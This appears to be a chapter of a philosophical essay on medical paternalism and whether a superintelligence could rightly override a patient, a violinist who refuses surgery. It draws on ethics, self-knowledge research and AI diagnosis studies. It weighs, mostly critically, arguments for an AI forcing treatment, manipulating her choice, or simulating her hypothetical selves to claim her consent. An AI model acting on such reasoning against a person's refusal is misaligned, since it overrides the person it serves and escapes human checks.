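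But a doctor with no expertise about ends can still know something about them. Groll thinks she may well know that Johnson is making a terrible mistake, as any sensible person might. She can argue with him or ask his family or priest to talk to him, so long as she does not present her opinion as a medical finding, but she still must not amputate.

Groll's correction makes Veatch's argument less useful against a superintelligence. Veatch showed that medical training does not teach a doctor what a treatment is worth to a particular patient. He did not show that only the patient could know this, so his argument would not apply to a system that understood both the disease and the patient.

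### How well doctors guess what patients want

Doctors do know more than patients about the medical facts. In a survey of 352 breast cancer patients and 89 health professionals about chemotherapy, also titled *Measuring decision quality*, the professionals' knowledge scores were on average 31 percentage points higher. Doctors are much worse at knowing what patients want. *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a 2012 report by Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn for the King's Fund, a British health think tank, calls a doctor's mistake about a patient's preferences a "silent misdiagnosis". A hospital investigates when a surgeon removes a healthy breast because of a laboratory mix-up, but nobody may ever notice when he removes a cancerous breast from a woman who would have refused the operation had she understood the alternatives.

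Their most striking figures concern breast cancer. Doctors believed that 71% of patients would rate keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also thought that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would rate living as long as possible a top priority, but only 59% did. These figures come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (Lee and colleagues, 2010), whose surveys averaged 17 patients and 21 professionals each. In a group of 17, 7% is about one woman, so the figures are poor evidence of how widely doctors and patients disagreed, though they are good evidence that they did.

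Mulley and colleagues also collected studies of what happens when patients learn more about their options. A review of 11 trials found that demand for major elective surgery fell by about 20%. In a Toronto trial, the share of patients with stable chest pain who preferred heart surgery or a procedure to open an artery fell from 75% to 58%. Information can also make patients more likely to choose surgery. Among patients with back pain, the share choosing surgery fell from 47% to 32% in those with slipped discs, which often get better without it, but rose from 29% to 39% in those with spinal stenosis, which usually does not. The evidence for benign prostate disease is less consistent. An observational study found a 40% drop in the preference for surgery, but two later trials were too small to be conclusive, and one of them suggested an increase.

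Mulley and colleagues present these results as failures by doctors to find out what patients want, but the patients were often mistaken too. Almost 90% of patients in one American study wrongly believed that opening a narrowed artery would reduce their risk of a heart attack. If their doctors had deferred to their first choice, many would have had the procedure for a benefit it could not provide. The results support Mill's preference for warning people over forcing them, since much of the benefit came from telling patients the facts and letting them choose again.

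Doctors and other outsiders can also misjudge what life with an impairment is like. In *The disability paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to assume that such lives are bad. The interviews do not show how large the outsiders' error is, and nearly half of this group gave a lower rating. A high rating may also reflect lowered expectations rather than goods that outsiders overlook. Still, a doctor who withheld treatment because he assumed that a disabled patient's life was hardly worth living would be relying on an unreliable assumption.

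This finding also gives some reason to doubt the violinist's own judgment. Before surgery, she too has no experience of a life without playing, and she may imagine it as worse than it would be, since people often mispredict their own feelings. Former musicians who have had the operation might know more about that life than she or her surgeon. A superintelligence could learn from all of them, which is a good reason for her to listen to it.

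### Machines that outperform doctors

Machines now beat many doctors at diagnosis, the part of medicine where expertise is easiest to demonstrate. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians. A preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or the AI started with a short summary and had to request each further finding from a separate "gatekeeper" model. The researchers then scored the final diagnosis and estimated the cost of the visits and tests. MAI-DxO uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the most useful tests.

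The system diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. Physicians got 22% right unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park Jung-min (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Park also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whereas the study used generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure whether patients fared better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Another *Science* study found that o1, a much older OpenAI model, also outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex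 diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

Each of Microsoft's cases had a known answer that did not depend on what the patient wanted. In Groll's terms, the system showed superior knowledge of means. Values mattered only when weighing the cost of tests. Somebody has to decide how much to pay for extra certainty, and a patient who is terrified of a missed cancer may want to pay more than a hospital does.

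Values matter much more when a system recommends treatments. Rosalind McDougall, in *Computer knows best?* (2019), examined IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups for doctors. Oncologists at a New York cancer centre had trained it, and it ranked treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. McDougall objected that this built in a goal that not every patient shares, and that the display did not show that the ranking depended on a value. She argued that a patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, and that it was not enough for doctor and patient to discuss them after seeing the list. She called for "value-flexible" systems that each patient could adjust to her own goals.

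The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that she had confused AI in general with machine learning, had overlooked how large data sets could make treatment more personal, and had failed to separate advice from decisions. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) later returned to the exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. Di Nucci is right to separate advice from decisions, since a ranked list overrides nobody and Mill allowed advice. But advice can still mislead. If the violinist saw surgery in green and the milder treatment in amber, she might take the colours for a medical finding when they expressed a preference for longer life. More data about patients like her would make the two survival figures more accurate without showing how much playing matters to her. A value-flexible system could give her both figures and let her judge what life without playing would be worth.

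### Would the same deference suit a superintelligence?

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, ask how much weight people should give to machines' advice in their own medical decisions. The case for giving a doctor's advice great weight depends on his knowledge, but also on other people being able to check medical claims against outcomes, and on the patient setting the goals of treatment and being able to refuse it.

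A superintelligence's medical claims would be fairly easy to check over time. If it gave each of a hundred patients a 75% chance of surviving ten years, researchers could check whether about 75 were alive at the end without understanding its reasoning. They could also ask former violinists whether they were glad they had surgery. They could not observe how the same people would have fared with the other treatment, though a trial could compare groups. But to say which group had done better, they would have to choose a measure of a good life, which is part of what the violinist and the system disagree about. A superb diagnostic record is therefore a good reason to trust the system's diagnoses, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what her survival is worth.

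Whether patients would still set the goals of their treatment depends on how people build and use the system. Their right to refuse treatment depends on the law, which protects it even when they are wrong. In a 1994 English case, a man with schizophrenia and a gangrenous foot refused to have his leg amputated below the knee. His surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%. The High Court found that he understood the decision and forbade the hospital to amputate without his consent. He survived, though this does not prove the surgeon's estimate wrong. The right protected him because a court could enforce it against a hospital. After a handover, in which AI gained lasting control over decisions that people or their institutions now make, perhaps nobody could enforce it.

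A defender of the superintelligence can object that, by assumption, it would know the patient's ends too. Doctors misjudge what patients want because they have little time and poor information. Researchers are already developing software to predict patients' wishes, and a superintelligence would predict them far better. This objection defeats Veatch's argument if the argument is only that doctors don't know their patients' ends.

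But knowing the violinist's ends would not by itself justify overriding her. If the system knows that playing matters to her as much as she says, it should agree with her choice. If she has misunderstood the odds, it can correct her. If it understands her ends perfectly but thinks she should have different ones, that understanding gives it no reason to overrule her. It needs a further argument that her ends are wrong, and medicine has never accepted a doctor's confidence that a patient's ends are wrong as permission to operate.

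The harder possibility is that she is wrong about her own ends and would choose surgery if she could fully take in what life would be like afterwards. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn come close to this case in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a BMJ article based on their report. They tell doctors to make a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what a patient would choose if she were fully informed. When a patient's decision seems to conflict with her stated priorities, the doctor should point this out and encourage her to think again. But they say no preference diagnosis is needed when a well-informed patient makes a choice that fits her priorities, because she has made that diagnosis herself.

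The violinist's choice fits her priorities, so a doctor following this advice would support it. A superintelligence might reply that knowing two percentages leaves her far from fully informed, and that it has predicted what she would want with full information. Medicine has no way to test that reply, because doctors usually check a prediction about a patient's wishes against what she chooses once she knows the facts.

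## Whether a person's own standpoint helps to make up their interests: theories from 1979

No medical test can check a claim about what the violinist would want if she knew everything, but some philosophers have used such claims to define a person's good. On their theories, something is good for her because she would want it if she were fully informed. These philosophers meant to keep a person's good tied to her own point of view. But if her good depends on what she would want with information she does not have, she may be badly placed to know it. If a superintelligence could work out what she would want, it would seem to have a strong case for overruling her.

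### The fully informed self

The simplest theory of this kind is that a person's good is getting what she wants. But people sometimes want things because of false beliefs. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, repeats Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. People can also gain new desires by learning more. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit has no desire to eat one, but if she would love it, trying one would presumably be good for her.

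The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a correction in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He imagined a person undergoing "cognitive psychotherapy", repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. Her rational desires are the ones that survive this treatment or result from it. Brandt counted only facts available to the science of her day. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the blogger Gwern, Don Loeb later objected that this made a person's good depend implausibly on when she lived.

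In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his situation with full, vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. This imagined, fully informed version of a person is the person's ideal adviser. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author use an example to explain why later theories rely on the informed self's advice instead of copying its desires. A fully informed person already knows when every film starts, so she has no wish to look it up, although an ordinary filmgoer may be right to do so.

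Railton thought a view of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could fail to appeal to him even when he was rational and informed. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to those of the person living it.

No human can meet the condition of full information, so for a long time the theories were fairly harmless. A doctor who claimed to speak for his patient's ideal adviser was guessing. A superintelligence, however, might be able to model the adviser in detail. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended such theories in 2012 as a promising basis for machine ethics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a related idea to humanity as a whole. In the violinist's case, a superintelligence could argue that her good is whatever her ideal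 adviser would want for her, that it can model this adviser better than she can, and that the adviser would want her to have the surgery.

### Whether one mind can compare all the lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. To compare a life of playing with a life after surgery, the adviser has to know what each would be like. It could study descriptions, but Sobel thought that a person can learn some things only by having certain experiences. So the adviser would have to live both lives, or do something equivalent.

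If the adviser lived each life in turn and remembered them all, the earlier lives would affect how it experienced the later ones. A woman who has known nothing but the violin has a kind of devotion that someone who remembers a hundred other careers cannot share. Sobel therefore considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But this adviser would look back on the lives from a point of view quite unlike those it had while living them, and might misjudge them. Sobel added that the process could drive it mad. It might also compare the ordinary person's life with the best it had experienced and conclude that that person would be better off dead, as someone might judge his own life after a severe brain injury. And since its views would change as it went along, it was unclear which should count.

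Connie Rosati raised a deeper version of this problem in 1995. Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, illustrates it with two choices. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she picks, but someone deciding whether to live attentively towards other people or stay stubbornly insensitive to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop. She can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser that could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer one. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

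Several of the replies collected in *Against utilitarianism* work better for a superintelligence than for a person. Gerald Beaulieu argued that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. Anton Tupa argued that the adviser could judge a life from facts about it, without adopting the outlook of the person living it. Stephen Campbell thought rough comparisons were good enough, because people make them every day. Gwern objected to Sobel's demand that the adviser never err, because almost any moral theory would fail that test.

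It is also far from obvious that living a life gives the best view of it. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky writes that if he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but that this is no reason to give him any. The violinist's predicted gladness is much less suspect than an addict's enthusiasm, but it too would come from someone the treatment had changed.

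These replies answer Sobel's worries about memory and madness, which concern minds like ours, fairly well. They answer Rosati's objection less well, because more memory would not solve her adviser's problem. Suppose the superintelligence understands perfectly how the violinist's life would feel to a woman devoted to playing, and how it would feel to a woman who had stopped minding. It still needs a point of view from which to rank the two lives. It could use the devoted woman's, the changed woman's or its own, but it cannot work out which to use by learning more about all three.

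Muehlhauser and his co-author suggest that the problem is smaller for a machine. Brandt and Railton wanted to define a person's good, so their accounts had to give an acceptable answer in every case. A machine that only has to find out what is good for someone can use an approximation. That is a sensible point, and the system would need only to be right more often than the person herself to justify overriding her. But if there is no fact about what her ideal adviser would prefer, there is nothing for the system to approximate better than she does.

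### Why the adviser should speak for her

Rosati's other objection is that even if the ideal adviser is possible, it is unclear why anyone should listen to it. In Norlin's example, a woman hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy, which she lacks, to understand what this does to them. It may then want her to be kinder for reasons that don't move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and is told that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

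Beaulieu (1997) answers that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be more considerate, the adviser's view connects to something she already cares about. This answer helps with people who are dissatisfied with themselves, but not much with the violinist, who may have no wish to become someone who can do without playing.

In an objection that *Against utilitarianism* also quotes, David Enoch (2005) questioned why anyone would idealise at all. We check the batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, fresh batteries would be pointless. Similarly, improving a person's judgment makes sense if her good is independent of it, but these theories deny that it is. A defender can answer that the petrol drinker wanted gin all along, so correcting his mistake gives him what he already wanted.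 This answer covers mistakes about means, but it is much less convincing when the information would change what a person wants for its own sake.

Horne thinks the theories produce too many advisers. Horne imagines a woman, Greenie, who wants health, meaningful relationships and an interesting life, and above all wants to protect the environment. With full information and perfectly consistent values, she might become a marine biologist, an investor in green technology or an eco-terrorist. These are all informed versions of the same woman, and they might find one another repulsive. One could favour the version most like her present self, but there are many ways to measure likeness, and the reason for idealising her was that her present self is often wrong. The versions could also vote, as Muehlhauser and his co-author suggest. Horne expects that some voting rule would produce a winner, but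 doubts that Greenie would have much reason to care about a result her other selves reached for conflicting reasons.

The violinist may have several informed selves too. One might accept the extra risk of dying, while another might have discovered a passion for teaching and want the surgery. If so, whether she would choose surgery if fully informed depends on which informed self we consider.

Horne's solution is to let the actual person choose which ideal self to trust. The person's ignorance is no objection, because full information has already removed the options that rested on mistakes. But nobody can survey all her ideal selves, so Horne relies on what she would choose if she could, and a superintelligence might predict that too. Horne also values the choice because it gives a person "ownership" over her life, which a hypothetical choice cannot do.

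### Four claims about her standpoint

Ideal adviser theories are one way of developing the standpoint claim, the claim that a person's own values and judgments partly make something good for her and do not merely report that it is. People who defend her authority over her life have meant at least four different things by it:

1. Her values fix what counts as good for her.
2. Nothing benefits her unless she endorses it.
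3. Choosing something herself adds to its value.
4. Some of her ends are unsettled until she decides.

Mill's knowledge premise, that a person knows her own good best, does not follow from any of these theories. Even if her good depends on her attitudes, someone else may be better at finding out what those attitudes are. Whether a man is jealous depends entirely on his own state of mind, but his wife may see that he is jealous long before he does. A friend may know better than a woman herself which jokes will make her laugh, even though nothing except her own reaction makes them funny to her.

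The claim that the violinist's values determine what is good for her therefore doesn't prevent a well-informed outsider from judging what is good for her, but he must judge by her values. A superintelligence that wanted her to have surgery because it valued long lives would have given no reason to think surgery was good for her. But suppose it found that, by her own values, life without playing was worth more than five-sixths as much as life with playing, the threshold above which surgery is the better gamble. On this first claim alone, surgery would then be better for her, even if she sincerely denied it.

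Some philosophers deny that a person's own standpoint helps to make up their interests. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), James Griffin held that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. On that view, value comes before desire and desires should respond to it, so an outsider can say that a person values the wrong things.

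Values that people acquire under oppression are also a problem for the claim. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), described how people stop wanting what they cannot have. A woman whose family taught her that girls should not perform in public may grow up with no wish to perform. If her values determine what is good for her, the family's prohibition has caused her no loss that she would recognize. Full information removes some such values, because many rest on false beliefs, but people may keep others even when fully informed.

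A defender can reply that only values formed without oppression or manipulation count. This is reasonable, but somebody then has to judge which of a person's values qualify, and a superintelligence might trace their origins better than she can. Suppose it discovered that a bullying teacher had convinced the violinist, at six, that she was worthless unless she played. She ought to hear about this, and it might change her mind, but it would not show that surgery was better for her. Most people's deepest attachments began in childhood without their consent, and after thirty years she may have excellent reasons of her own to keep playing.

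### Endorsement

Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint goes further by making a person's acceptance of something a condition of benefiting from it. He distinguished it from the weaker view that a good thing benefits a person anyway, and benefits them more if they accept it. On Dworkin's view, someone forced to pray gains nothing from it if he thinks his prayers are worthless, however valuable prayer may be. The idea is attractive in cases like prayer, where much of the point of an activity depends on the attitude of the person doing it.

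The view that a person's standpoint helps to make up their interests is less attractive in other cases. A man who nurses his dying brother for a year may be so depressed that he thinks the year was a waste, but he could be wrong, and the year may be one of the best things in his life. Richard Arneson criticised Dworkin's wider account in "Cracked Foundations of Liberal Equality", a chapter of *Dworkin and his critics*. In *Liberal Equality*, Clayton (2014) responds to Dworkin's later work with the worry that if liberal politics depends on one account of living well, it threatens the political autonomy of citizens, who may not share that account.

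Even if the constraint is true, it gives the violinist little protection. She rejects surgery now, but the superintelligence predicts that she would be glad of it later. If later acceptance counts, the system can know in advance that the condition will probably be met, and her present refusal only delays her acceptance. Dworkin saw this danger and refused to count endorsement that someone secures by weakening a person's ability to reflect on the change. His restriction rules out brainwashing, but it does not obviously rule out an operation on her hand that leaves her mind as sharp as before.

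She might be glad to be alive and still never accept that anyone had the right to operate. The endorsement constraint would not support that objection, because the constraint concerns what makes her life better rather than who was entitled to decide. Supporting it requires the arguments from consent and sovereignty, which do not depend on what benefits her.

### The value of having chosen

According to the third claim, a life is better for a person partly because she chose it. Mill's chapter on individuality contains something like this. Unlike the first two claims, it describes a value that an outsider cannot provide by knowing more. Even a superintelligence that knew exactly how valuable the violinist's choice was could not give her that value by choosing for her.

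The protection has a limit, though. On the earlier scale, being alive without playing is worth *v*. Let *k* be the value of having made the choice herself, and suppose for simplicity that *k* counts whether or not she survives. The milder treatment, which she has chosen, is worth 0.75 + *k*. Forced surgery is worth 0.90*v*, leaving aside the harm of using force. If *v* is 0.9, forced surgery is worth 0.81, so her own choice is better for her if *k* is above 0.06. If *k* is above 0.15, forced surgery can never be better for her, as long as life without playing is worth no more to her than life with it.

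Those are small amounts, and anyone who thinks choosing matters at all might accept them. But if the milder treatment gave her only a 5% chance of surviving, *k* would have to be above 0.76. Choosing would then have to be worth about three-quarters of a whole life with the violin, which is hard to believe of a single choice. Defenders of this claim could say that choosing is worth more when the decision matters more, which would help, but the system could also estimate how much more.

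If the superintelligence convinced her by honest argument to have the surgery, the result would be worth 0.90*v* + *k*, which is always more than forcing her would be worth. On these terms, it would be justified in forcing her only if it had failed to convince her and the gap was still large enough.

### Deciding and predicting

The fourth claim raises a different difficulty for the outsider. If a person has not settled one of her ends, nobody can infer it from her present attitudes, because she has not yet formed the relevant attitude.

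The American philosopher Richard Moran explains the point in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book about self-knowledge. He takes from Sartre the case of a gambler who has resolved to stop. To work out whether he will gamble tonight, the gambler can look at his record, as a friend would, and his record is bad. Or he can treat the question as his to decide, and resolve again not to gamble. If he only consults his record, he has begun to treat himself as another person whose behaviour he has to predict. Moran thinks much of a person's authority about her own mind comes from her ability to make up her mind, rather than from a better view of what is in it.

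Mill's knowledge premise treats each person as the best observer of herself, a role that a better observer could take over. On Moran's account, she is also the one who decides, and an observer does not take over that role by seeing more. But Moran is writing about attitudes such as intentions and beliefs. A patient who decides on a treatment does not make it the one that will cure her. Moran's account applies to a person's interests only if her good depends partly on her ends and she settles some of those ends by deciding.

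With that addition, the claim avoids the faulty inference. It does not depend on her knowing more than others do, since until she decides there is nothing to know about that end. Even if a superintelligence could predict how she will decide, a prediction that she will go on playing would give it no reason to stop her. And if it operates before she has made up her mind, the decision it predicted never takes place. To justify overruling her, it must claim that she would decide differently under better conditions, and then explain which conditions, and which of her possible informed selves, have authority over her.

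A more serious objection is that if deciding on an end could make it good, nobody could ever choose her ends badly. The claim needs to be narrower. Ruth Chang, whose view Horne compares with the proposal about ideal selves, argues that people can create reasons by committing themselves when their other reasons have run out. On this version, the violinist's commitment can settle how much playing matters only within the range that her other values leave open. Those values plausibly leave the choice open if she has a 75% chance of survival if she keeps her playing and 90% if she gives it up. If the chances were 5% and 90%, they would leave it open only if a life without playing might reasonably be worth less than one-eighteenth of a life with it, and someone who also loves her children and enjoys her friends could hardly think that.

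### Choices that change what she values

The surgery might also change the values she would use to judge it. L. A. Paul made such choices a distinct topic in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) distinguishes two parts of Paul's account. Some experiences teach a person things she could not have known beforehand, such as what it is like to have a child. Some also change her preferences and her sense of who she is, and many of life's largest choices do both.

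Only the second part helps the violinist against a superintelligence. The first part just gives her a reason to listen to the system's forecast of a life she has never lived. Ji writes that a model cannot remove a person's "first-person uncertainty" about a future that may change her. Ji may be right, but if nothing else were in doubt, an outsider without this uncertainty would seem better qualified to choose.

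Suppose that surgery would change her values: she now puts the value of life without playing at 0.7, but afterwards she would put it at 0.9. By her present values, surgery is worth 0.63 and the milder treatment 0.75, so she should refuse surgery. By her later values, surgery is worth 0.81, so she should have it. The superintelligence can know both figures exactly and still not know which treatment is better for her. If it averages her present and later values, surgery comes out better only when the later ones get more than two-thirds of the weight, and the figures do not determine what that weight should be.

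Someone who thinks a person's good is independent of her attitudes can easily say that there is a correct weight and that the system might know it. This is harder for anyone who accepts that her values fix her good, because she has two sets of values that conflict over which should count. If anything settles the matter from her own point of view, it is presumably her decision about whether to become a person who no longer minds. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, on whom Ji also draws, called it "opting" when someone faces a transforming choice as her own, and distinguished it from drifting into a new life or being coerced into a new outlook. Forced surgery followed by contentment would be closer to coercion.

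On Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, which Ji presents as the constructive counterpart to Paul's, a person can work towards values she does not yet fully understand. The violinist could aspire to a life without playing, perhaps by starting to teach or compose before the operation. A superintelligence could help her, and might know better than anyone which attempts would succeed, but she would still have to take up the project herself.

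### Nesov on superintelligence and decisions

Vladimir Nesov applies a similar thought to AI in the post *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024). He grants that a superintelligence could do almost any task better than a person and might even predict her decisions better than she can. But he denies that it could make decisions for her that would still be hers. The laws of physics already govern everything she does without taking her decisions away, and he thinks foreknowledge need not take them away either. If the system showed her a formal proof that she would have the surgery, she could refuse, and the supposed proof would be wrong. The proof would control her only if she habitually obeyed proofs about herself.

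Readers objected that a system able to predict the violinist could also steer her. One compared the system to a person heating a kettle, who does not direct each molecule but clearly controls whether the water boils. By choosing what the violinist hears and when, a superintelligence might lead her to accept either treatment, and the decision would feel like her own. Nesov replied that if the manipulation is strong enough to do this, the person who was supposed to decide is no longer present.

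That reply is plausible if the system rewires her brain, but less so if it only introduces her to a contented former violinist at a well-chosen moment, as a kind friend might. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), Nesov tries to distinguish influence that leaves her intact from influence that replaces her. He imagines all the histories a person might have lived through and excludes those in which someone rewrites her mind. Her decisions across the remaining histories, taken together, could show which decisions are legitimately hers. He admits that deciding which histories are legitimate and how to combine them takes further judgment, and he wants most of that judgment to come from the person herself, within the histories.

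The construction protects her values from a manipulator, but it also gives the superintelligence something new to compute. Nesov accepts that a person might keep her influence "even if from within hypothetical worlds" that a superintelligence imagines. If it ran the violinist's legitimate histories and she chose surgery in most of them, it could claim her authority for the operation while she was refusing it in hospital. Nesov's argument that prediction does not take away her agency would not rule this out, because in his sense the decision would still be hers, even though she would have no chance to make it now, in the only history in which anyone is going to operate on her hand.

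## How often people misjudge their own good: psychology and economics from 1998

Mill's knowledge premise is partly factual, so psychologists can test it without settling what makes a life good. If a competent adult knows her own feelings and circumstances better than outsiders do, she should be fairly good at predicting how she will feel, and she should describe herself more accurately than her friends do. Since the late 1990s psychologists have tested both predictions, and some legal scholars and philosophers have used the results to argue against Mill's ban on paternalism.

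### Predicting one's own feelings

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as the end of a romance, a refusal of tenure, an election defeat or rejection by an employer. The psychologists proposed that people soften bad news for themselves without noticing, and so don't allow for this in their forecasts. In the tenure study, academics awaiting a decision expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years, but academics who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. Because these were different people, the comparison shows an average error, not how wrong any one person was.

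People's errors in predicting their own feelings and tastes do not all run in the same direction. The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2025) includes among these errors expecting feelings to be stronger than they turn out to be, exaggerating how closely future tastes will resemble present ones, and believing that feelings will be less intense in the future than they are now. Intense feelings also tend to fade faster than mild ones, so people may stop being upset about a disaster sooner than about a nuisance.

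Researchers also dispute how large the errors are. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues argued that part of the effect came from how researchers asked their questions. Participants thought they were predicting how they would feel about an event, but later reported how they felt in general, when the event might not be on their minds. When both questions concerned feelings about the event itself, such as an election result or an exam grade, the forecasts were accurate. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, two of the original researchers, replied in 2013 that the bias was real and the published evidence still supported it. Even if Levine is right, someone choosing between two treatments needs to know how she will feel in general. The violinist might correctly predict how sad she will be whenever she thinks about playing, but overestimate how often she will think about it.

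The experiments count against people's authority about their future feelings, but they also rely on the part of the knowledge premise that concerns present feelings. The psychologists checked each forecast by asking people how they felt once the event had happened, because they had no better source.

For the violinist, the size of the error matters as much as its direction. Suppose she values life without playing at 0.7, a loss of 0.3 from life with it. Surgery is the better gamble only if life without playing is worth more than five-sixths, or about 0.83. If the true loss is 0.2, life without playing is worth 0.8, and surgery is still the worse choice. If the true loss is 0.15, half what she thinks, life without playing is worth 0.85 and surgery is better, at least if her feelings are all that counts. A surgeon who knows only that people generally exaggerate such losses cannot tell whether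 she has exaggerated hers enough to make surgery better.

### Asking someone who has been there

She might do better to ask other people. Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, had women students predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to TIME, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile listing details like his home town and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100, and they predicted more accurately. The experiment had only 25 women by the paper's count, but a second one, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them, had the same result. In its report to its funder, on Grantome, the team adds that strangers' reports were as useful as friends', and that it replicated the results in a Korean sample, which is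 some reassurance but not an independent replication.

The study counts against Mill's view that general presumptions are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases, since a single stranger's rating was more useful than a description of the man. It gives less support to paternalism, because the stranger made no decisions for the women. They made their own forecasts, which were better when they had the stranger's rating.

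People did not recognise the better information, which is a problem for a defender of warnings. Both the participants and independent judges expected the photograph and profile to be more useful. If the violinist hears that most former players are content, she may reply that they were never as devoted as she is, and she may be wrong. A superintelligence with an accurate forecast might then fail to persuade her with the evidence.

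### What friends know better

The psychologist Simine Vazire studied whether people know their own personalities better than their friends and relatives do. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl tested people's ratings of themselves, and other people's ratings of them, against their daily behaviour. Vazire later concluded from this line of research, in a grant report on Grantome, that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

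Vazire (2010) reports in *Who Knows What About a Person?* that people are better judges than others of their own less visible traits, such as a tendency to anxiety, while others are better judges of traits that people strongly want or do not want to have. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality, with some people rating themselves too high and others too low. People close to them often rated them more flatteringly, but still gave higher ratings to those who were in fact cleverer or better looking.

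In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire writes that people have so much at stake in judging their own personalities that their motives distort what they see. Mill treated a person's stake in her own life as a reason to trust her with it. If Vazire is right, that stake can also make people worse judges of themselves, so Mill's premise that people care most about their own good partly undermines his premise that they know it best.

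But Vazire also advises trusting people about their own mental and emotional lives, and Mill's argument depends most on that knowledge. The violinist probably knows better than anyone how much she dreads giving up playing, but her friends may know better whether she would make a good teacher. A sensible decision about surgery might depend on both kinds of knowledge.

### From human error to paternalism

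The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, drew on research of this kind to restate Mill's claim as a hypothesis. In *It's For Your Own Good!*, Sunstein (2013) wrote that whether people's lives go best when officials leave them to find their own path is "largely an empirical question". In terms of the formula for the value of an override, he treated the outsider's chance of being right as something to measure, and it might be high for some decisions and low for others.

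In *The Storrs Lectures*, given at Yale, Sunstein (2013) argues that people neglect the future, overlook costs that sellers do not make obvious, are unrealistically optimistic and misjudge probabilities. He calls the results "behavioral market failures". His most striking example is a finding that cigarette taxes appear to make smokers happier. If smokers always chose what was best for them, a higher price should leave them worse off.

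Sunstein mostly favoured mild remedies, such as warnings, disclosure and default rules that people can opt out of, and he preferred to correct people's means while leaving their ends alone. He also granted Mill's side that officials know less than individuals about what those individuals want, that they make the same mistakes as everyone else, and that lobbyists influence them. He imagined a Millville, where a flat ban on paternalism would produce the best results, and a Benthamville, where officials would do better to intervene when private errors were likely and official ones were not. He thought only evidence could show which of them the real world resembled.

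The distinction between means and ends is less clear when people mispredict their feelings than when they misjudge a product. Someone who buys a refrigerator that costs more to run than she expected has made a mistake about means. If her aim was to feel good, someone who mispredicts her feelings has also made a mistake about means. But Sunstein cites a survey in which people said they would sometimes give up their own happiness for their family's happiness, control over their lives or a sense of purpose. If the violinist plays for one of these reasons, mispredicting her happiness is not a mistake about means.

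The philosopher Sarah Conly thought that Sunstein's mild remedies were often too weak. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) proposed banning cigarettes, limiting restaurant portions and personal debt, and requiring people to save more. About a fifth of American adults still smoked after decades of warnings, and she thought most of them wished they did not. She compared them to a man about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would tell him what it was and, if he refused to believe her, grab his arm. For Conly, the only test of a paternalistic law is whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden of being constrained.

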